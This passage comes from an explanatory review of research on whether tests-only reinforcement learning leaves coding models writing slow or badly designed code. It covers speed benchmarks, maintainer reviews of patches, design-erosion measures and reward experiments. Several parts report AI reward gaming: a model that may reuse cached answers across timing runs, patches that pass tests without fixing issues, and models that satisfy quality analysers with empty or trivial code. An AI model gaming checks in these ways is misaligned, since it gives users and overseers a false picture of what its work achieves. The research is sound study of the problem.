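(The full benchmark's rates for matching the expert are not comparable with those in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate there is 40.1 per cent, although it solved only 25.6 per cent of the tasks. Jing and colleagues must therefore have calculated it on a smaller set, which they call "comparable tasks".)

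In one example, a program matches each time in a long list to the latest earlier entry in a sorted table. The original searches the table again for each one. Both lists are in order, so the expert's version goes through them together in a single pass, which cuts the running time from 0.98 to 0.09 seconds. GPT-5.4's version took 0.06 seconds.

The other program picks the k highest scores from a list. The original sorts the whole list, which takes 11.8 seconds. The expert's version keeps only the best k items seen so far and takes 1.07 seconds. GPT-5.4's version took 0.03 seconds, about 37 times faster than the expert's, although the excerpt that Jing and colleagues print uses the same method as the expert's. The rest of the program may contain a real improvement, or it may save its answer and reuse it in later timing runs, a trick that SWE-fficiency's software rejects.

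Models did far worse on programs for graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of small operations at once. GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program for 82 per cent of the tasks on ordinary processors but only 2.4 per cent of the GPU tasks, or 3 out of 125. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best on the GPU tasks of the six models compared, with 18.4 per cent. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these low scores, since the expert's version ran out of time in the one GPU example that Jing and colleagues print.

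### Programs written from scratch

All three benchmarks start from a working program, which makes the task easier in one respect because the model can see what is slow. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* points out that a model writing a program from scratch in a single answer must choose its algorithm before anything has run.

It cites two results on contest problems for that harder setting. On the Venus benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 89.1 per cent of the problems but scored 56.9 per cent on a measure that ranks its programs' speed against human solutions. On BigO(Bench), Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 70.0 to 43.5 per cent when a program also had to belong to the best complexity class, meaning that its running time had to grow as slowly with input size as that of the best solutions.

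The BigO(Bench) result is the clearer sign of slow algorithms, because well over a third of the model's successes no longer count under the stricter rule. The gap between o4-mini's speed score and the share of problems it solved is harder to interpret. If the speed measure works like an ordinary percentile, there is no reason to expect the two figures to match, and a score of 56.9 would mean that o4-mini's programs are slightly faster than the typical human solution. Both models are also well behind current ones.

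### Why agents stop short of the expert

Agents on the two library benchmarks often stopped well before they reached the step limit, which may partly explain why they fell short of experts. In SWE-fficiency, an agent could take up to 100 actions per task, but when it fell short of the expert, it had typically stopped after 30 to 50. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing, which means accepting the first measurable improvement instead of looking for a better one. On GSO, three-quarters of attempts ended before 100 steps, although the agents were allowed at least 200.

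A pass/fail reward could teach agents to stop early, since improving a program that already passes earns nothing. But stopping early isn't always a mistake. In SWE-fficiency, the shortest attempts were the ones that beat the expert, because the agents found those improvements quickly. An agent that stops at 40 actions may also have run out of ideas.

There is better evidence that agents often didn't know where to look. More than 68 per cent of the experts' total gain came from functions that the agent never edited, even though agent and expert changed the same file more than half the time. Shetty and colleagues also found that some agents misread the cause of a slowdown. Some tried to run Python code in parallel where the language's locking prevents it.

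When agents did find the right place, they often chose a narrow fix. In one pandas task, comparing two columns was slow because the library converted the results to general-purpose Python objects. The expert removed the conversion in every case, for a 20.5x speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed it only for columns without missing values, for a 2.3x speedup. On GSO, o4-mini favoured trivial changes in about 30 per cent of its attempts. It once tried to speed up an image library by switching on compiler optimisations, although the project's normal build was already optimised.

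The programming language matters too. On GSO, o4-mini passed 21 per cent of the tasks that needed only Python but 4 per cent of those involving C or C++. Less practice with low-level code, or the greater difficulty of changing such code without breaking it, would explain this gap more readily than a reward that ignores speed. Claude 3.5, also tested on GSO, attempted the kind of low-level change that the expert had made to an image library, and its version crashed.

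## Is code that passes the tests also well designed?

Researchers can time a program to measure its speed, but they have no equally direct measure of design. Instead, they have asked maintainers whether they would accept a model's code, counted duplicated lines and oversized functions, and had agents extend their own earlier programs.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of patches for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads an issue and edits the project, and its patch succeeds if it passes the tests for that issue.

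METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the issues, written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would for a real contribution, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

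The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which their projects had once accepted. This time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR treats the shortfall as noise in such decisions and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34 per cent of the issues, the model's adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50 per cent. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. METR counts a patch that fails the tests as rejected.

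On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of the issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 per cent, or about 33 per cent after the adjustment.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68 per cent figure, which comes from a small sample of 47 patches. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 80 per cent. The gap would remain across that range, from roughly 15 points at the bottom to 29 at the top. The adjustment also assumes that noise affects human and AI patches equally, but the maintainers may have recognised code that was already in their project.

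### Poor quality or broken code?

Maintainers rejected many patches for reasons unrelated to design. For each rejection, they gave a main reason: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two are functional failures that the tests missed. Better tests could catch them, and a pass/fail reward based on those tests would then penalise them. That reward would not penalise low quality, however thorough the tests were. The 24-point gap includes rejections for all three reasons, so it overstates the effect of quality.

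The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches failed only on quality in cases where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

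The step to Opus 4 looks like the result of training that rewards only tests, but the step to Sonnet 4.5 doesn't. Anthropic doesn't publish its full rewards, so either change could have come from the reward, the data or something else. Still, the step to Sonnet 4.5 shows that quality can improve while test scores rise.

METR also found what it calls weak evidence that the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, which removes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

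METR also warns against treating the results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems. The study provides little evidence about architecture, because the human patches for these issues changed only about 17 lines on average.

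### Turning maintainers' standards into a score

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, cites METR's work as a reason for building a benchmark, FrontierCode, around whether a maintainer would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write. Each task took more than 40 hours to write. The maintainers turned their standards into a list of checks. Some are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would not accept a patch that failed them. Blockers include correctness and may include performance or a limit on which files the patch changes. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the checks it passes.

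Ordinary tests and scripts check what they can. One check runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. For readability and design, a language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written criteria.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores: 51.8 per cent on all the tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent on the hardest 50. Scores have since risen, and LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 per cent on the hardest 100 in October 2026. That figure comes from a revised edition, which gives zero to any run that consulted a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. This rule can only lower scores, but the revision may have included other changes.

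A FrontierCode score mixes functional failures with quality failures, just as METR's gap does. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it gains if developers come to care about qualities that older benchmarks miss. But one of Cognition's examples clearly isolates a design flaw. The task, in a C++ project, was to create a `LOG_WARNING` function and use it for every warning the program prints. For multi-line warnings, the maintainer wanted the first pattern below, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the second.

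```cpp
// The whole message goes through the new function
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Only the first line does
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will send the first line to the file and leave the rest on the screen.

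### Why a single task hides the cost

A design flaw causes trouble when the code is next changed. Suppose one program states a business rule in a single place and another repeats it in nine files, and that an agent edits each copy correctly 98 per cent of the time. Both programs pass today's tests. When the rule changes, the agent updates the first program correctly with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. After five such changes, the probability that every edit was correct is about 0.90 for the first program and 0.40 for the second.

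In RLVR on separate tasks, well-designed and badly designed code both earn a reward of 1 if they pass the tests, and good design may even take more effort. If a cleaner structure takes c units of extra effort and saves s units on each later change, it saves effort overall only when the number of changes exceeds c / s. A task that ends with the first test run has no later changes, so the extra effort saves nothing.

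A benchmark that stops after one task also misses the effects of poor design. To measure them, the benchmark has to make the agent extend code shaped by its own earlier decisions.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets up this situation with 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. (Figures differ between versions of the paper, and these come from the one with 36 problems and 15 models.) In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it.

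At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new specification and its previous code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. One is verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 1,000-line program has 200 lines that match a pattern and 300 duplicated lines, with 60 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 440 / 1,000, or 0.44.

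Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few large functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent routes through a function, which goes up by one with each `if`, loop or similar branch. Each function f then has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f).

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

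Claude Opus 4.7's solution to one problem shows how this grows. Its main function first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the model had replaced that tool with a hand-written loop containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The figures below for the main function are real, while those for the rest of the program are invented to complete the sum.

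| | First checkpoint | Eighth checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the main function | 13 | 92 |
| Lines in the main function | 38 | 240 |
| Mass of the main function | 13 × √38 ≈ 80 | 92 × √240 ≈ 1,425 |
| Mass of all other functions, each with complexity 10 or less (invented) | 320 | 640 |
| Erosion | 80 / 400 = 0.20 | 1,425 / 2,065 = 0.69 |

The cut-off at 10 makes the measure a little crude. Splitting the final main function into a dozen pieces with a complexity of 8 each would reduce erosion to zero, even if the pieces made no sense on their own.

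No model completed any problem from start to finish. The table shows the share of checkpoints at which selected models passed all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, and the share at which they passed the core tests for the new features.

| Model | All tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
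| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Erosion increased during 77 per cent of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53 per cent of the human projects, and it rose about five times faster in the agents' code, by 0.026 per checkpoint.

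Most of the gap between the agents and the human projects exists in the first version, before the agent has extended anything, so that growth accounts for less of it than the word "erosion" suggests. A typical problem has five or six checkpoints, so a rise of 0.026 at each adds up to about 0.12 by the end. If the agents average 0.68 over the whole problem, they must start at around 0.62, already far above the human projects. Some of the gap may also be due to the kind of program, since one large function makes up much of the total in a small command-line tool but much less in a mature library with hundreds of other functions. A checkpoint that adds a whole feature also isn't the same amount of work as the interval between two sampled commits.

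### Do the flaws make later work harder?

In SlopCodeBench, more eroded code is barely more likely to fail at the next checkpoint. The correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate is −0.018, which is almost no evidence that design flaws lead to later failures. Erosion is slightly better at predicting the cost of model usage at the next checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.167, but program length is a much better predictor, at 0.502.

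The share of checkpoints that pass their core tests falls from 64.6 per cent at the start of the problems to 35.5 per cent at the end, and the average cost more than doubles. But later checkpoints require changes to larger programs and may be harder, so the decline doesn't show that poor design is the cause. Perhaps nearly all the agents' programs are eroded enough that the differences between them don't matter, or perhaps erosion doesn't measure the flaws that matter.

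The earlier covariance formula gives a rough estimate of how much it would help to reward programs for surviving later extensions. Erosion has a standard deviation of about 0.20 across checkpoints. If half the programs passed the next checkpoint and the correlation between erosion and passing were the published −0.018, keeping only the programs that passed would lower average erosion by 0.004. That correlation pools different models and problems, and comparing attempts at the same problem might give a stronger one. Even so, a reward for surviving one more extension may select only weakly for the tidiness these measures capture.

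### When the prompt prescribes the architecture

SlopCodeBench lets agents choose how to structure their code, whereas Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, tell them what structure to use. Every task asks for the same web service, a blogging site's back end with 19 operations, and the same 291 checks test its behaviour. Only the web framework and the structural requirements vary.

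One requirement is a "clean architecture" with four layers, which handle web requests, business logic, data models and storage. Each layer has its own directory and may depend only on the layers below it. Other requirements specify a database, or an object-relational mapper (ORM), which is a library the program must use to access the database. Separate programs check whether the agent has complied.

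Among the model and agent combinations that did reasonably well without these requirements, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all the requirements applied. Architecture accounted for only part of this drop. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differ in a single requirement, and estimated that requiring the clean architecture lowered the share by 9.1 points, while requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered it by 19.3.

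Four of the combinations took on the requirements in the same order, which makes the effect of architecture easy to see:

| Model and agent | No structure required | Clean architecture | With PostgreSQL | With PostgreSQL and ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
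| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with the layered design than without it, while GPT-5.2 scored 29 points lower. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable, but a layered design clearly doesn't affect every model equally.

The agents rarely ignored the architecture. In a sample of 194 failed runs by one model, only 1 per cent failed mainly because they broke a structural rule, while about 71 per cent had logic errors. Without the compliance checks, the average drop would be 28 points instead of 30. So the models can mostly produce the required layout, but some make more mistakes when they do. For those models, design and correctness seem to compete, as the theory of a tight shared budget would predict, although too little practice with layered code would produce the same pattern.

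Dente and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the architecture. A layered design is supposed to help when the service changes later, but in these tasks the agent wrote the service only once.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Working software changes all the time, so any later problems should show up in real projects. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by when a Cursor configuration file first appeared, and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file.

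The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that didn't. Suppose an adopter's total complexity rises from 1,000 to 1,700 while that of similar projects rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Dividing the adopter's growth factor of 1.7 by the others' 1.2 gives 1.42, so the estimated effect of Cursor is a 42 per cent rise. This estimate is right only if both groups would have grown by the same factor without Cursor. The two groups followed similar paths before adoption, but a team that adopts Cursor may also have decided to work faster or to start something ambitious.

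Complexity rose by an estimated 41.6 per cent and warnings from a static analyser rose by 30.3 per cent, and both increases lasted. The adopters also added more code, but that increase was significant only in the first two months. There was no clear change in duplicated code.

Complexity here is a total for the whole project, so it grows whenever the project does. In a second model that controls more closely for codebase size, Cursor's effect on warnings disappears and its effect on complexity falls to about 9 per cent, so most of the extra warnings came from having more code. The remaining 9 per cent increase in complexity is the better evidence that the code itself became more complicated.

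That second analysis also gives some support to the idea that complexity slows later work. Its coefficient implies that when a project's complexity doubles, the number of lines added in the following month falls by about 39 per cent. (He, Miller and colleagues report a 64.5 per cent decrease, but if both quantities are in logarithms, as in the rest of their study, that figure is the increase when complexity halves.) Fewer new lines don't always mean less progress, because useful work may consist of deleting code.

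The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time. It does not include the models of 2026.

### Is the reward to blame?

He, Miller and colleagues suggest that models write opaque code "perhaps because training objectives prioritize passing tests" over readability. They can't test this conjecture with their data, because they don't know which models the projects used or how those models were trained, and because developers decided which code to keep.

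A rival explanation is that models learn to write untidy code by imitating humans, and would do so whatever their later reward. The human projects in SlopCodeBench are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because even those with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33 for erosion and 0.21 for verbosity, well below every model in the comparison. But pretraining data also includes tutorials, short scripts and forum answers, where a single long function is normal, and models may be reproducing those habits.

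A shortage of training data could also explain why an architecture is hard to follow. Agents passed only 18.5 per cent of the checks with the web framework Hono. Dente and colleagues suggest a shortage of data as the cause, because running Hono in their set-up required an adapter that may be rare in the data. This explanation is less convincing for FastAPI and Django, which are both popular. Agents passed only about 25 per cent of the checks with either, compared with roughly half with the simpler Flask. Dente and colleagues attribute the low scores to conventions that FastAPI and Django apply without showing them in the code.

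Agents often lack context that a human designer would have. In SlopCodeBench, an agent writing the first version of the search tool doesn't know that five more languages are coming. A developer on a real project would probably have heard about the plan, or could ask. Until someone mentions those languages, keeping the program simple is a reasonable choice.

How a requirement is given to the model also matters. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) discusses *Constraint decay* alongside an experiment called CodeSpec, which gave models architectural rules for complex tasks either as text or as programs that check the rules. The pass rate was 43.8 per cent with text and 71.8 per cent with the checking programs. The same model can evidently combine structure and correctness much more often when it gets feedback on its mistakes, so a fixed trade-off learned from the reward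 can't be the full explanation.

Single attempts also lower quality. Human code in an established project has usually been reviewed and later cleaned up, but the METR agents' code had not. Finally, the main SlopCodeBench prompt asks only for a working solution, so good design was unrequested as well as, presumably, unrewarded. Prompts that did ask for cleaner code lowered both measures substantially from the first checkpoint.

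Differences between developers are harder to explain in these ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 pass nearly the same share of core tests in SlopCodeBench, with the same specifications and prompt, but their erosion scores are 0.49 and 0.75. If core tests are a fair measure of general ability, ability can't explain that gap. Some of it may come from the coding agents, since each model runs in its own company's agent, which adds its own instructions. The rest presumably comes from training, possibly from the data, the reward or a learned preference for a certain style.

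These studies all test finished models, as the speed benchmarks do, so none compares the design of a model's code before and after training on correctness alone. An experiment to test this could follow the ones on speed, except that the starting model and each trained copy would have to build and extend the same programs. Researchers could also use the forecast described earlier, which takes little compute, by checking whether the starting model's passing programs are more tangled than its failing ones.

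## What happens when speed or code quality is added to the reward?

If models write slow or untidy code because the reward ignores speed and design, rewarding them should improve both. The RLPF experiment suggested this works for speed, though it had only one training run per reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, researchers at Meta trained copies of the same models with dozens of different speed rewards. Some rewards made the programs much faster, others had almost no effect, and a few left the model unable to solve any problems.

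### Tests that can tell fast programs from slow ones

The Meta researchers began with 12,275 contest problems from CodeContests, whose original tests are too small to measure speed. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs. The researchers drew 15 tests from each program and kept those on which human-written solutions gave the same answer. This gave them about 353,000 large tests for measuring speed and 430,000 new tests of correctness.

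After removing unreliable problems, they had 2,723 left, which they call DMC-Optim. Only 1,302 of these had enough variation in the running times of correct human solutions to make speed worth rewarding. With the original tests, fewer than 4 per cent of problems would have had enough. They used 1,000 of the 1,302 for training and kept the other 302 for testing.

They timed programs on machines separate from the training job and regularly retimed known human solutions to correct for changes in the machines' speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

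A trained model's score comes from ranking each of its correct programs against human solutions to the same problem. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps, as percentages of all the programs it wrote.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Pass/fail, new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
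| Raw running time, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| Raw running time, new tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Pass/fail, half-second limit on each new test | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| Correct and ranked in the fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

### Why raw running time made a poor reward

The obvious way to reward speed is to give correct programs a higher score the faster they run. On the original tests, this had almost no effect because timing noise is about as large as the differences in running time between programs. On the new tests, the model wrote slightly faster programs than it did with pass/fail training on the same tests, but it solved fewer problems.

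In one comparison, a coarse speed reward worked better than a precise one. The researchers gave every wrong program −1 and every correct one a score for speed. When the score rose smoothly with the program's rank, 24.3 per cent of the model's programs were correct and in the fastest half, compared with 29.8 per cent when the score depended only on whether the program was in the fastest 30 per cent. The researchers think the smooth score passes timing noise on to the model. With a threshold, a small timing error matters only for programs close to the cutoff.

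The most successful reward combines correctness and speed in a single condition. It ranks the program's time on each test against the human times, averages the ranks, and gives credit only if the program is correct and its average is in the fastest 30 per cent. A correct program that misses the threshold gets no more credit than a wrong one. Even so, the model solved about as many problems as with pass/fail training on the same tests. The 0.7-point difference is well within the variation between training runs, while the 10.7-point gain in the fastest half is far outside it.

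A half-second limit on each test did nearly as well as ranking against humans, but with a two-second limit the fastest-half score reached only 22.1 per cent. A pass/fail reward can therefore teach speed without a separate speed term, provided the tests are large and the time limit separates good programs from mediocre ones.

The method also worked on larger models. For the 32-billion-parameter CWM, the fastest-half score rose from 30.7 to 50.4 per cent, while the share of correct programs barely changed, from 69.8 to 70.2 per cent. The new tests made training about 25 per cent slower, and rewarding rank instead of a plain pass added less than 5 per cent.

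### Was the model ignoring speed or unable to achieve it?

Much of the ability to write fast programs was present before speed was rewarded. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original pass/fail reward wrote at least one correct program in the fastest half on 41.1 per cent of problems when given ten attempts, compared with 18.0 per cent when given one. Speed training raised the ten-attempt figure to 56.1 per cent, so it also helped the model find fast programs that it had seldom or never written before.

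The Meta experiments also come closer than the earlier studies to a before-and-after test of correctness-only training. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 32B on the original pass/fail reward and measured it at steps 1,000 and 10,000. The share of correct programs rose from 49.2 to 54.8 per cent, but the share that were both correct and in the fastest half went from 22.2 to 21.1 per cent. Although that small fall could be noise, the share didn't rise, so the whole net gain in correct programs was in the slower half. In the same period, a copy trained on the ranking reward went from 23.4 to 39.6 per cent in the fastest half and ended with slightly more correct programs than the pass/fail copy.

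This looks like neglect, because the correctness-only model kept roughly the same number of fast programs and gained slow ones. As in the RLPF experiment, this result doesn't show that any existing solution became slower.

### Which speed rewards damaged correctness

How the reward combined correctness and speed made a large difference. The rewards below were all applied to the 7-billion-parameter model, and all count code as fast if it ranks in the fastest 30 per cent.

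| How the reward combines them | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half |
|---|---|---|
| One condition: correct and fast | 46.2 | 31.3 |
| Speed counts only after correctness | 47.6 | 29.8 |
| Sum of a correctness score and a speed score | 35.8 | 25.4 |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Speed alone | 0 | 0 |

The sum does badly because a fast wrong program still gets the speed score. Without a reward for correctness, the model stopped solving problems altogether, presumably because a program can easily finish quickly if its answer doesn't matter. The larger CWM did much better with the sum, scoring 68.3 per cent correct and 49.9 per cent in the fastest half.

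Strict time limits also reduced correctness. When the researchers based each test's limit on the human times for that test, 31 to 36 per cent of the programs were correct after 5,000 steps, compared with 41 to 43 per cent in similar runs.

Correctness did fall with the best rewards on LiveCodeBench, where the researchers set no time limit. CWM solved 29.8 per cent of the hard problems after ordinary pass/fail training and 25.8 per cent after training with the ranking reward. This resembles the trade-off that Zheng and colleagues found on hard problems. But pass/fail training with the new correctness tests, and no speed reward, had already lowered the score to 27.3 per cent, so more than half of the loss seems to come from the change of tests.

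Correctness may have held up so well because of the kinds of speed-up the model learned. The researchers gave a language model pairs of programs, one from CWM trained for speed and one from CWM trained on the original pass/fail reward, and asked it why the faster one was faster. Among the 174 pairs it could classify, the speed-trained program was faster because of quicker input and output in 47 per cent and because of small savings, such as avoiding temporary lists, in 34 per cent. Better algorithms, better data structures and mathematical shortcuts accounted for about 15 per cent.

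A quicker way to read input works with almost any algorithm, so adopting one hardly interferes with getting the algorithm right. The result also means the large gains in rank overstate how much the model learned about algorithms. However, the judge may have missed some subtler improvements, since it identified the faster program only 68 per cent of the time.

Drawing more samples alone recovers some of the speed. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers drew 20 samples from each model. The speed-trained CWM won 83 per cent of the time when they compared the median correct programs, but 66 per cent when they compared the fastest correct ones.

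### Adding the scores together in Afterburner

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to improve programs over several rounds. In each round the model receives the problem, the current program and its measured time or memory use, and then writes a new version. The software keeps the new version only if it performs better.

Their GRPO reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, correctness and efficiency. Keeping a working program correct earns 0.5 for correctness, and breaking it costs 1. If E_in is the running time of the old program and E_out that of the new one, the efficiency score is

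tanh((E_in − E_out) / E_in).

The formula doesn't restrict this score to correct programs, so a fast program that fails can score higher than a slow one that works. If correctness and efficiency had equal weight, a new version that still worked but took ten times as long would score 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, while one that no longer worked but ran in a hundredth of the time would score −1 + 0.76 = −0.24.

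On average, the method worked well. After ten rounds, the model solved 61.7 per cent of the test problems, compared with 48.7 per cent for a copy trained by imitation. Its average speed score, the share of human solutions that a program matches or beats in speed, was 45.2 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for the copy.

The average hides an increase in very slow programs. On one of the 300 test problems, the untrained model wrote a correct program that was slower than every human solution. The trained model did so on 22. It also wrote a program faster than every human solution on 24 problems, compared with two for the untrained model. Solving more problems can't explain the slow programs, because o4-mini solved nearly 90 per cent and wrote none that were slower than every human solution. Du and colleagues attribute the increase to wider exploration, which they had encouraged by removing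 the KL penalty.

The shape of the efficiency score may also have contributed, because the score barely changes once a program is a few times slower than its predecessor. A version that takes three times as long scores −0.96, and one that takes ten times as long scores about −1.00.

### Correctness first, then speed

Feng and colleagues train the model in two stages. The first uses DPO on pairs of programs: 90 per cent of the pairs contrast a correct program with a wrong one, and 10 per cent contrast a faster correct program with a slower one. The second stage uses reinforcement learning and rewards speed only if the program passes every test.

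Instead of timing programs, the reward counts the processor instructions they execute, a measure that varies less between runs. Among the correct programs in a group, the slowest scores 1 and the fastest scores

min(2, 1 + log(N_slow / N_fast)),

where N_slow and N_fast are their instruction counts. If the slowest needs four times as many instructions as the fastest, the fastest scores 2. If it needs only 10 per cent more, the fastest scores about 1.10. A program that fails a test scores 0.

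GRPO partly undoes this scaling because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a group consists of two correct programs, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether their rewards are 1.10 and 1 or 2 and 1. Feng and colleagues suggest that this magnifies errors in the speed measurements, and found that correctness under GRPO fell later in training. They therefore use RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the same rewards, the advantages would be ±0.10 and ±1.

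The fairest comparison is with their model trained by DPO on correctness alone.

| Training | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf solved | Mercury speed | Mercury solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on correctness alone | 84.60 | 87.20% | 71.45 | 87.11% |
| Two stages | 88.82 | 84.32% | 79.04 | 90.78% |

The two-stage model wrote faster programs on both benchmarks. It solved more problems on one and fewer on the other, so the extra speed did not consistently reduce correctness.

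Training on speed alone reduced correctness, even though every DPO pair contrasted a faster correct program with a slower correct one. The model solved 74.7 per cent of EvalPerf, down from 77.5 per cent before any of this training.

### Rewarding tidy code

Robeyns and Aitchison tried a similar experiment on design, with their score from static analysers. Their GRPO reward is

0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality.

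Besides the flaws already mentioned, the analysers look for overcomplicated functions, hard-coded passwords and slow ways of joining text. Standard benchmark problems were too simple to show many of these flaws, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 200 new problems. They trained each model with and without the quality term. The table shows the scores on held-out problems, first without the quality term and then with it.

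| Model | Quality | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766, 0.878 | 0.567, 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859, 0.894 | 0.601, 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791, 0.864 | 0.305, 0.217 |

Code quality rose in all three models when the reward included a quality term. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer, but this is true only of Qwen and Llama. OLMo passed more than a quarter fewer tests with the quality term.

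The model could have raised its score by learning to satisfy the analysers without writing better code. To check, the researchers showed human evaluators pairs of Qwen's programs, one from each version of the training, without revealing which was which. The evaluators preferred the program trained for quality in 78.6 per cent of 159 comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72 to 84 per cent. This is good evidence that short programs became more pleasant to read, but little evidence about architecture, because nobody had to change the programs afterwards.

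Robeyns and Aitchison print an example that shows both the improvement and its limits, a function that adds up the numbers at certain positions in a list. The model trained without the quality term wrote a version that imports a library it never uses and catches an error that can't occur. The model trained with the term left out both and labelled the types of the function's input and output. It also added a special case for an empty list, which Robeyns and Aitchison count as an improvement, but the rest of the function would have returned zero anyway.

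### How models game a quality score

An empty program would score well on a reward for quality alone, because it has no tangled functions or insecure calls. In a review of 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, Kadam reports that optimising a single automated quality signal encourages this kind of gaming. Some models trained by reinforcement learning wrote trivial code, and some repairs passed an analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers.

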